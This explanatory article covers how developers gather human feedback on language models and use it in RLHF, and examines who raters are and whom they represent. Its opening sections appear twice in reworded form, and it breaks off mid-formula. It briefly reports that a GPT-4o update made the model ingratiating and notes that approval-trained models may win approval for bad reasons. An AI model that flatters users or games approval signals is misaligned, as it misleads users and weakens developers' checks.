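# Feedback on deployed AI systems: who gives it, how models learn from it, and whom it represents

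## What counts as feedback, and how does it change a model?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but may not answer the person who typed it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had received only this initial training, produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3, which had received further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Part of that further training relies on people's judgments about which responses are better.

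Feedback is any human judgment or reaction that a developer uses to change a model's behaviour. The most deliberate kind comes from raters, whom developers recruit, usually for pay, to judge model responses. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with the same method, with small changes.

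Users also give feedback, sometimes without meaning to. Explicit user feedback is a reaction the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up on a ChatGPT response. Implicit user feedback is a judgment the developer infers from what a user does or writes next, such as keeping an edit or repeating a request. The preprint survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) cites WildFeedback, a dataset built from logs of real conversations, as an example of implicit feedback.

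Public input means views on model behaviour gathered through an organised survey or deliberation. One example is Collective Constitutional AI. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it as a method in which an outside body, picked because it is representative or has a similar claim to legitimacy, chooses the principles a model should follow. Complaints come from people who object to something a system has already done. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it had made the model ingratiating (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

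Developers also use training signals that are not feedback in this sense, such as scores from other models and automatic checks like running a program against its tests. They often use these signals alongside human judgments in the same training process, and a scoring model may follow principles that people wrote, but no person has reacted to the particular response.

The form of a judgment matters as well as its source. A choice between two responses is quick to make but records only which one the person preferred, not by how much. A numerical rating records the strength of a judgment, but people use the same scale in different ways. A written comment can explain what was wrong, which helps a human reader most but is hardest for a training algorithm to use directly.

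### From a comparison to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for using such judgments to change a model's behaviour. InstructGPT is an old example, but its training stages are still the standard way to explain RLHF, and Ouyang and colleagues documented them in unusual detail.

The researchers first trained GPT-3, OpenAI's general text model at the time, to imitate good responses that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model could follow instructions tolerably well.

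Next, a contractor saw one prompt with four to nine responses and ranked them. Ranking is efficient because one ordering yields many pairwise comparisons, from six for four responses to 36 for nine. Most of the roughly 33,000 prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors judged the responses and had to guess what each customer had wanted.

The researchers then fitted a reward model, a second model that predicts from human judgments how well a response would fare. It takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which is much older than language models, connects these numbers to choices between pairs:

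P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73 because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. The comparison indicates which response raters would probably prefer, not whether either is good.

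Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give high probability to the choices raters made. The error on each comparison is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example above, a rater who picks A adds an error of about 0.31, and a rater who picks B adds about 1.31. Training lowers the total error over all the comparisons. The fit is never perfect, partly because people differ. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into groups, reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of raters not in that data with 69.6%. How to combine conflicting judgments is a separate problem, but fitting one score to everyone's choices already adopts one solution to it.

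The language model itself changes again only at this stage. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The InstructGPT team used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage. The model is learning from predictions of human approval, so training will optimize for any systematic mistakes in those predictions.

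That is the reason for a penalty on drifting from the starting model. Training maximises the reward minus a second term:

r(response) - β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The average of the logarithm over the new model's responses is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the new model has become ten times as likely as the old one to produce a certain response, that response carries a penalty of 2.3β, which its reward has to offset. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the new model closer to the old one but limits how much it can change to increase reward.

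Lambert shows that the best model under this objective takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β at 1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 2.7. Weakening the penalty by lowering β to 0.1 raises that factor to about 22,000, and the response with the highest reward gets nearly all the probability. In this idealised form, RLHF only reweights responses the starting model could already produce, so a response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

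The method worked by the measure its designers chose, which was raters' preferences. Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But performance fell on several public language tests. A stronger drift penalty lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on the two tests the team tried. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in helped more.

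RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. Some methods train the language model on pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward model. The most familiar is direct preference optimisation. Developers also do a lot of reinforcement learning without raters, on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

### Weights, written rules and release decisions

RLHF changes a model's weights. It can use a great many judgments at once, but it loses the reasons behind them. A user who gives a thumbs-down because an answer was rude sends the same signal as one who does so because it was wrong. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a further reward signal in training the GPT-4o update, so users' reactions can change the weights just as raters' rankings do.

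Feedback can also change the written rules that a developer trains its models to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company has made many changes to it since 2024 in response to feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. A written rule can preserve the reason behind an objection, and outsiders can read the rule and argue with it. But revising the Model Spec does not by itself change ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and it acknowledges that training may lag behind a revision or teach something that contradicts it.

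Finally, feedback informs decisions to release or withdraw a version. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions, and compares the versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. After a release, complaints can lead to a rollback within days and without any retraining, as they did with GPT-4o. But a rollback undoes the whole update, so withdrawing the April 2025 update also meant losing its work on memory and fresher data.

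The same feedback can be used in more than one of these ways. OpenAI used thumbs-up data both to train models and as a measure in its pre-release tests. This overlap weakens the tests as a check on the training, because a model that has learned to get approval for bad reasons will tend to do well on a test that counts approval.

### One round or many

A developer can collect comparisons once, fit a reward model, train the language model against it and stop. Ouyang and colleagues noted that these steps could also repeat, with raters comparing responses from the newest model and developers using those comparisons to train a new reward model and then a newer language model. Most of their own comparisons, though, used responses from earlier versions trained by imitation. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, though their makers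 no longer publish the full details.

As training changes a language model, its responses become less like those that raters compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Repeated rounds of feedback help correct for this by adding new judgments of the current model's responses, known as on-policy data.

Repeated rounds with hired raters differ from a live feedback loop, in which people's use of a released model produces the data for its next update. Hired raters judge what the developer shows them, whereas a released model affects that data by influencing what users ask and who keeps using it.

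### Two meanings of "representative"

When a developer calls a group of people representative, it may mean that the group has the same make-up as a stated population, for instance in age, sex and region. That is the statistical sense of the word. In the political sense, a representative has authority to speak for others. People can be representative in one sense without being representative in the other. Respondents to an opinion poll may mirror a country without having a mandate to decide anything, and a member of parliament decides on behalf of constituents whom she may not resemble at all.

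InstructGPT's raters were not representative in either sense. Ouyang and colleagues called the group "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them. They also wrote that they did not consider their raters, their customers or themselves the right source of preferences. Recruiting a wider pool would have made the raters resemble those affected more closely, but it would have left open whether the raters' judgments ought to bind the company.

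Coyne's philosophical analysis of RLHF, presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability, gives three accounts of what raters are for. In the first, called extension, raters apply the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. The right raters are then those who best predict what the designers would say, and a developer may drop people who often disagree. Raters might be asked, "Which best fits company policy?" On this account, the pool is meant to represent only the designers, so its failure to represent other people is not a flaw.

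## What counts as feedback, and how does it change a model?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but may not answer the person who typed it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had received only this first kind of training, produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3, which had received further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Part of that further training relies on people's judgments about which responses are better.

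Feedback is any human judgment or reaction that a developer uses to change a model's behaviour. The most deliberate kind comes from raters, whom developers recruit, usually for pay, to judge model responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors to write and rank responses for training OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI used the same training method, with small changes, for ChatGPT.

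Users also give feedback, sometimes without meaning to. Explicit user feedback is a reaction that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up on a ChatGPT response. Implicit user feedback is a judgment that the developer infers from what the user does or writes after a response, such as keeping an edit or repeating a request. The preprint survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) cites WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from logs of real conversations, as an example of implicit feedback.

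Public input means views on model behaviour gathered through an organised survey or deliberation. One example is Collective Constitutional AI. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it as a method in which an outside body, picked for its representativeness or a similar claim to legitimacy, chooses the principles a model should follow. Complaints come from people who object to something a system has already done. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that the update had made it ingratiating (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

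Developers also train models on scores from other models and on automatic checks, such as running a program against its tests. They often use these signals alongside human judgments in the same training process, and the scoring model may follow principles that people wrote, but the signals are not feedback in this sense because no person has looked at the particular response and reacted to it.

The form of a judgment matters as well as its source. A choice between two responses is quick to make but doesn't record how strongly the person preferred one. A numerical rating records strength, although people use the same scale differently. A written comment can explain what was wrong, but a training algorithm cannot easily use it directly.

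### From a comparison to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known procedure for using such judgments to change a model's behaviour. InstructGPT is an old example, but its training stages are still the standard way to explain the method.

Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3, OpenAI's general text model at the time, to imitate good responses written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model could follow instructions tolerably well.

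Next, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking is efficient because one ordering yields many pairwise comparisons, six for four responses and 36 for nine. The roughly 33,000 prompts came from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves. When a customer had supplied the prompt, the contractor had to guess what that customer wanted.

The researchers then fitted a reward model, a second model that predicts from human judgments how well a response would fare. It takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which is much older than language models, connects these numbers to choices between pairs:

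P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73, and the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73 because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt, and the comparison shows which response raters would probably prefer, not whether either is good.

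Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give high probability to the choices raters made. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. In the example above, a rater who picks A adds an error of about 0.31, and a rater who picks B adds about 1.31. Training lowers the total error over all the comparisons. The fit is never perfect, partly because people differ. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into groups, reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. Fitting one score to everybody's choices is already a particular way of combining conflicting judgments.

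The language model itself changes again only after the reward model is trained. It generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The InstructGPT team used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage. Because the language model is learning from a prediction of human approval, training will also adjust it to fit any systematic mistake in that prediction.

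That is the reason for a penalty on drifting from the starting model. Training maximises the reward minus a second term:

r(response) - β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The average of the logarithm over the new model's responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to produce a certain response, the penalty for that response is 2.3β, which its reward has to offset. The developer sets β, and a smaller value lets the model move further from the old one to increase its reward.

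Lambert derives the ideal solution to this objective. The best model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. With the penalty weight β at 1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, the same advantage multiplies them by about 22,000, and the highest-scoring response gets nearly all the probability. In this idealised form, RLHF only reweights responses the starting model could already produce, so a response that started with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

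The method worked by the measure its designers chose. Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But performance fell on several public language tests. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in helped more than strengthening the drift penalty, which lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on the two tests the team checked.

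RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. Some methods, including direct preference optimisation, train the language model on pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward model. Developers also run large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where no rater takes part.

### Weights, written rules and release decisions

RLHF changes a model's weights using many judgments at once, but it loses the reasons behind them. A thumbs-down for a rude answer counts the same as a thumbs-down for a wrong one. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that its GPT-4o update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as another reward signal, so users' reactions can change the weights just as raters' rankings do.

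Feedback can also change the written rules that a developer trains its models to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company has made many changes to it since 2024 in response to feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. A written rule can preserve the reason behind an objection, and outsiders can read the rule and dispute it. However, changing the Model Spec does not by itself change ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and it acknowledges that training may lag behind a revision or teach something that contradicts it.

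A third way feedback changes a model is by informing decisions to release or withdraw a version. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. After a release, complaints can lead to a rollback within days, as they did with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A rollback undoes the whole update, so returning to the earlier version also meant losing work on memory and fresher data.

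A single reaction can affect a model in more than one of these ways. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to teach models how to apply the Model Spec's principles. The same kind of reaction then counted in the tests before release. This weakens the tests as a check on the training, because a model that has learned to get approval for bad reasons will tend to do well in a test that counts approval.

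### One round or many

A developer can collect comparisons once, fit a reward model, train a language model against it and stop. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could also repeat the process, using raters' comparisons of responses from the newest model to train a new reward model and then a new language model. But most of their own comparisons came from the earlier versions trained by imitation. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, though their makers do not publish the full details.

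As training changes a language model, its responses become less like those that raters compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Repeated rounds of feedback help because raters can judge on-policy data, which comes from the version of the model currently in training.

Repeated rounds with hired raters still differ from a live feedback loop, in which people's use of a released model produces the data for its next update. Hired raters judge what the developer shows them. In a live loop, the released model influences what users ask and who keeps using it, and therefore the data for the next version.

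### Two meanings of "representative"

A developer who calls a group of people representative may mean that it has the same make-up as a stated population, for instance in age, sex and region. This is the statistical sense of the word. In the political sense, a representative has authority to speak for others. The respondents to an opinion poll may resemble a country's population without having any authority to make decisions for it. A member of parliament has authority to decide on behalf of her constituents, even if she doesn't resemble them.

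InstructGPT's raters were not representative in either sense. Ouyang and colleagues called the group "clearly not representative" of the people who would use or be affected by the models. They also did not claim that their raters, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences. A wider pool of raters would have resembled those people more closely, but it would not have settled whether the company should have to follow the raters' judgments.

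The answer depends on what raters are for, and Coyne distinguishes three accounts of their role: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. The right raters are those who best predict what the designers would decide, and a developer may drop people who often disagree with the designers. A suitable question for these raters is "Which best fits company policy?" They do not need to represent the public.

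Coyne places InstructGPT here, partly because OpenAI's researchers tended to turn away would-be raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The fit is imperfect because Ouyang and colleagues name their own preferences as one influence on the model, alongside those of the raters and the customers. Their instructions also asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" responses, and a rater could reasonably have wondered whose idea of harmless to apply.

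If raters instead provide evidence, they know something the designers do not, and the choice of raters depends on what that is. A developer needs raters with medical knowledge to check a medication dosage. It needs a diverse pool to learn how a response might hurt people, because people in different situations notice different harms. A small group may deserve more places in that pool than its share of the population. To find out whether a community considers a phrase offensive, the developer needs either a cross-section of that community or people who are good judges of its opinion. In that last case, disagreement among raters is part of the finding. If 30% object, that share is the result the developer wanted, and discarding the minority as noise would lose it.

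Raters with authority give the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and sets two conditions: the group must be a random or otherwise representative selection of the public, and the developer must consent to be bound by it. This links the two meanings of "representative", since resembling the public is part of what gives the group authority, though it is not enough by itself. OpenAI collects the public's views on its Model Spec, but its own staff approve the final text, so on Coyne's terms those views are much closer to evidence than to authority.

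Coyne argues that raters who work under a company's instructions can still have authority over it, just as governments create independent agencies and then submit to their decisions. The comparison is limited because a law usually protects an agency from the government that set it up, while a developer that merely promises to respect a panel can change its mind. Coyne does show that the same pool of raters cannot serve as both authority and extension. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with it has removed the independence on which their authority would rest. If it still describes the result as the public's decision, it shifts responsibility for choices that it made itself.

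Coyne advises choosing raters task by task. A model's tone can be left to the designers' taste, and so to extension. Coyne thinks whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer, is a matter for authority. The question has a factual answer, but declining to give it is a political choice. If there are separate pools of raters, someone also has to decide how much each pool should count when their judgments conflict. Coyne leaves this problem open, and the decision could itself rest with the designers, with experts or with the public.

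## Who gives the feedback, and who is missing?

According to Coyne, the right raters depend on what a developer wants from them. In practice, raters are the people who applied for the work and passed its tests, and users' reactions come from those who bother to click. Neither group necessarily resembles the people who use a model, or those who never use it but are affected by it.

### What developers disclose about their raters

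Ouyang and colleagues sent a voluntary survey to InstructGPT's 40 or so raters, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Three-quarters were under 35. For legal reasons OpenAI could not hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech, and considered their answers.

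The customers who supplied most of the prompts for comparison were also a narrow group. For most of the project, they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. Each comparison was usually judged by only one contractor to save money, so the data seldom show whether a second person would have chosen differently.

A headcount can also overstate how many people shaped a model. For *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to search the web before answering, OpenAI used 56 contractors, and five of them supplied about half the data.

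Developers have since disclosed less. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the public documents behind six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He found nothing on how OpenAI selected raters for GPT-4 or its successors up to GPT-5. Anthropic's researchers had reported in 2022 that all their raters lived in the United States and 68% were White. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, the company says only that outside platforms hire and manage the workers, and what kinds of task they do. Google wrote that it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether these included collecting preferences. An outsider therefore cannot compare a current model's raters with its users.

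### How much do groups differ?

The make-up of the rater pool matters mainly if people prefer different responses. Academic and commercial researchers have recorded who their participants were to test whether preferences differ.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. Of these, 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person to hold two conversations on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial where they lived. A participant typed an opening message, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation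 then continued with the top-rated model. Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, participants received no guidelines on what made an answer good.

The ranking of the models depended on whom the researchers counted. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, Meta's llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and the French company Mistral's mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the results varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate, and the regional groups are small subsets of the 1,500 participants.

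People also differed in what they chose to talk about. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did, and Americans raised abortion more often than people from any other region. These differences complicate any comparison of ratings, since a model can look unpopular with a group only because that group asks about things the model handles badly. But different questions do not explain all the disagreement. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, in almost the same words, and still differed over which answers were best.

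Kirk and colleagues then tested what would happen if a few participants chose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from samples that matched the US and UK populations, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to make a poor choice. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well than a mixed group's choices did. More surprisingly, the choices of groups of 100 white Americans seemed to suit the US population slightly better on average than those of 100 representative Americans. But they suited non-white people worse, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed.

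Even within the US sample, no model was most participants' favourite. When the most popular one appeared beside three others, participants preferred it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random.

A much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), comes from Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to paid participants. The project, called HUMAINE, collected judgments of 28 models from 23,404 people in the UK and the US. Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters, but its staff published the data for others to check. Participants chose a subject and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model or declared a tie, once overall and once for each of four qualities, including reasoning and communication style.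 The researchers recruited separately for 22 groups defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics.

Age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did better with older participants. A developer that asked only Americans aged 18 to 34 would instead have ranked Mistral's magistral-medium first, but it came fifth among Americans aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one.

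Ranks can exaggerate a disagreement, because Petrova and colleagues could not reliably separate many of the lower-placed models, and a small change in preference can move such a model several places. HUMAINE also does not establish whether age is the main dividing line in general, because it did not divide people by gender, education or income and covered only two rich English-speaking countries. Together with PRISM, it does support the narrower conclusion that changing the mix of raters can change which model a developer thinks is best.

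### Four filters

Differences between groups would do less harm if everyone were about equally likely to give feedback. Recruitment, language, the terms on which companies may use data, and people's willingness to react make some people more likely to give it than others.

Recruitment limits who can give feedback. PRISM's participants came from Prolific, whose workers outside the UK and US were mostly in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues set up 33 country-specific studies so that countries with more workers wouldn't crowd out the rest. They could buy samples matched to census data only for the UK and the US. They acknowledge that including these samples, of 300 people each, tilted the dataset towards two countries that are already over-represented in AI research. The full sample still leaned White, Western and educated.

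Ordinary quality checks further narrow the pool of people who give feedback. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) compared ways for a model to present its answers, using 428 people hired through Prolific. All were native English speakers in the United States who regularly used chatbots, had a job and held at least a bachelor's degree. Each had completed more than 1,000 previous tasks, with over 90% approved. Only 2.3% were 65 or older. Each requirement can be sensible, but together they exclude someone like a retired bus driver trying a chatbot for the first time, whose difficulties a developer might particularly want to know about.

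Language can also exclude people who live in well-represented countries. PRISM accepted only English speakers. Its participants from Latin America or Africa do paid online work in English, and their views may differ from those of their neighbours. A language classifier labelled about 96% of InstructGPT's dataset as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the real share might be 99% or more. The researchers generally told contractors to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked, though some contractors used a translation service for simple instructions in other languages. Contractors reading a translation can tell whether an answer is on topic, but they can't reliably judge whether the original was polite or natural.

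A company's terms determine which users' conversations it may train on. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). The setting that allows this is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, and switching it off excludes only new conversations from training. OpenAI trains on data from its products for organisations only if the customer opts in. These products include ChatGPT Enterprise, Business, Edu, for Healthcare and for Teachers, and its service for software developers (the full list is in OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*). For the developer service, only the owner of an organisation's account can opt in.

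Anthropic's terms for its Claude models now work in a similar way. Until 2025, the company trained on users' conversations only if they had switched a setting on. It then began using them unless people switched the setting off, as Wheeler reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to commercial services such as Claude for Work, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* explains that if a user allows training, the company may keep new or resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days, and that the five-year period also covers feedback on Claude's responses.

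These rules depend on the type of account, so a developer may train on some of a person's conversations but not others. By default, OpenAI does not train on a question about a dosage that a nurse asks ChatGPT for Healthcare at work, but it may train on questions the same nurse asks at home on a free account. There are good reasons to protect patients' and employers' information, but this also limits what developers learn about how their models perform in hospitals, schools and offices.

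Giving feedback can override an opt-out. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service* quotes a clause under which, "Even if you opt out, we will use Materials for model training" in two cases, one of which is when the user has given feedback on the material. Users who opted out to protect their privacy therefore have a reason not to press the thumbs-down button, even when an answer is bad.

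### Who chooses to react

Most users who can react to a response don't. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 people for nine weeks as they used Cider Chat, a programming assistant inside Google. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations included a reaction. Hearts were even rarer in Meta's data, at about 0.1% of messages.

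The main problem is self-selection, the bias that arises because people choose whether to give feedback. Low numbers matter less, since a popular product can still collect plenty of reactions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, warns that people who use the thumbs buttons are "a self-selected subset" and that the conversations they rate probably over-represent very good and very bad ones. The researchers therefore advise against comparing rates in this data with rates in ordinary use, though they consider trends within it informative. But a trend can mislead if the kind of people who click the buttons changes over the same period.

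A group that reacts to answers more often can supply most of the positive labels, even if another group uses and likes the model just as much. Suppose two groups each send a million messages, and the model's answers delight the sender 20% of the time in both, or 200,000 times per group. If people in the first group react to one in 100 of these answers and people in the second react to one in 800, the first group supplies 2,000 positive labels and the second supplies 250. The first group therefore supplies 89% of the labels. Only about 0.11% of all messages draw a reaction in this example, which is close to the rate Meta found, so a rate like Meta's is compatible with a large imbalance.

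Now suppose the developer tries a new version that delights the first group slightly more often, 22% of the time, but the second group only half as often as before, 10% of the time. The first group's positive labels rise to 2,200 and the second's fall to 125, for a total of 2,325, which is about 3% more than before. A developer that saw only the labels would think the new version was an improvement, but the number of delightful answers has fallen from 400,000 to 320,000.

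Collecting reactions for longer would not help, because the first group would still give 89% of them. The developer would only become more confident in the wrong conclusion. Self-selection does little harm when the groups like the same things, but the developer cannot tell from the reactions alone whether they do.

### What weighting can and cannot correct

Survey researchers often deal with an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily than others'. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

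A group might make up half the public but only 200 of a developer's 1,000 raters, or 20%. To match the public, each of its members gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each of the other 800 raters gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Each group then counts as 500 raters. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second prefer response A, weighting raises the overall share preferring A from 46% to 55%, a majority.

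The price is precision, because the result now depends heavily on 200 people. A standard formula expresses this as an effective sample size:

effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights here add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 200 × 6.25 plus 800 × 0.390625, or 1,562.5. Dividing the square of the first sum, 1,000,000, by the second gives 640, so the 1,000 weighted raters give about as precise an estimate as 640 raters in the right proportions would. For a result near 50%, the usual margin of error grows from about 3.1 percentage points to 3.9.

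That is often a reasonable tradeoff, and HUMAINE uses a more elaborate version of the same idea. Petrova and colleagues estimated a general strength for each model, then an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, and averaged the adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the population. They added the three adjustments together, which assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on the preferences of Black and white participants. The estimates would therefore largely miss a preference found only among older Black participants.

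Weighting cannot represent a group with no raters, because there are no answers to weight, and more elaborate statistics cannot solve this problem. Everyone in PRISM speaks English, so giving its Indian or Brazilian participants more weight would only amplify the views of English speakers from those countries.

The other limit is that weighting treats the recruited members of a group as typical of the rest, which the raters' own data cannot confirm. Suppose that half of the under-represented group above does online work and 70% of this half prefers A, while only 30% of the other half does. The true figure is then 50% for the group and 45% for the whole public. But all 200 of the group's raters came from the half that works online, so the weighted estimate is still 55%. The unweighted estimate of 46% was closer, but only by luck.

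With users' reactions, it is also hard to know who clicked. In the example of the two groups, a developer that knew the reaction rates could count each of the second group's 250 labels eight times. This would balance the groups but reduce the 2,250 labels to an effective sample of about 890. The developer would also need to know which group each user belonged to, and a thumbs-up doesn't record the user's age, religion or income. Asking for such details would improve the weights but intrude on users' privacy.

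### Choosing raters by lottery

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested whether a more representative set of raters would change a trained model. Sortition means choosing people by lottery. Organisers of citizens' assemblies combine it with quotas so that the people chosen resemble the public, and the researchers did the same with PRISM's participants.

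The panel was drawn from the 1,394 PRISM participants who had supplied usable comparisons, with quotas to match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could satisfy the quotas had 145 members. Many different panels of that size met them, so an algorithm designed a lottery among these panels. It maximized the chance of selection for the person least likely to be chosen, then for the next least likely, and so on.

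The hard panel was one draw from this lottery. The researchers trained a model only on those 145 people's choices, which came to 5,737 comparisons. For the soft panel they kept all 57,750 comparisons and weighted each rater by the chance of being drawn. Someone with a 30% chance would have six times the influence of someone with a 5% chance. In both cases they averaged each rater's comparisons first, so that people who had supplied more of them did not count for more. The training error, or loss, for the soft panel was:

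soft-panel loss = (1/145) × sum over all raters of (chance of selection × average loss on that rater's comparisons)

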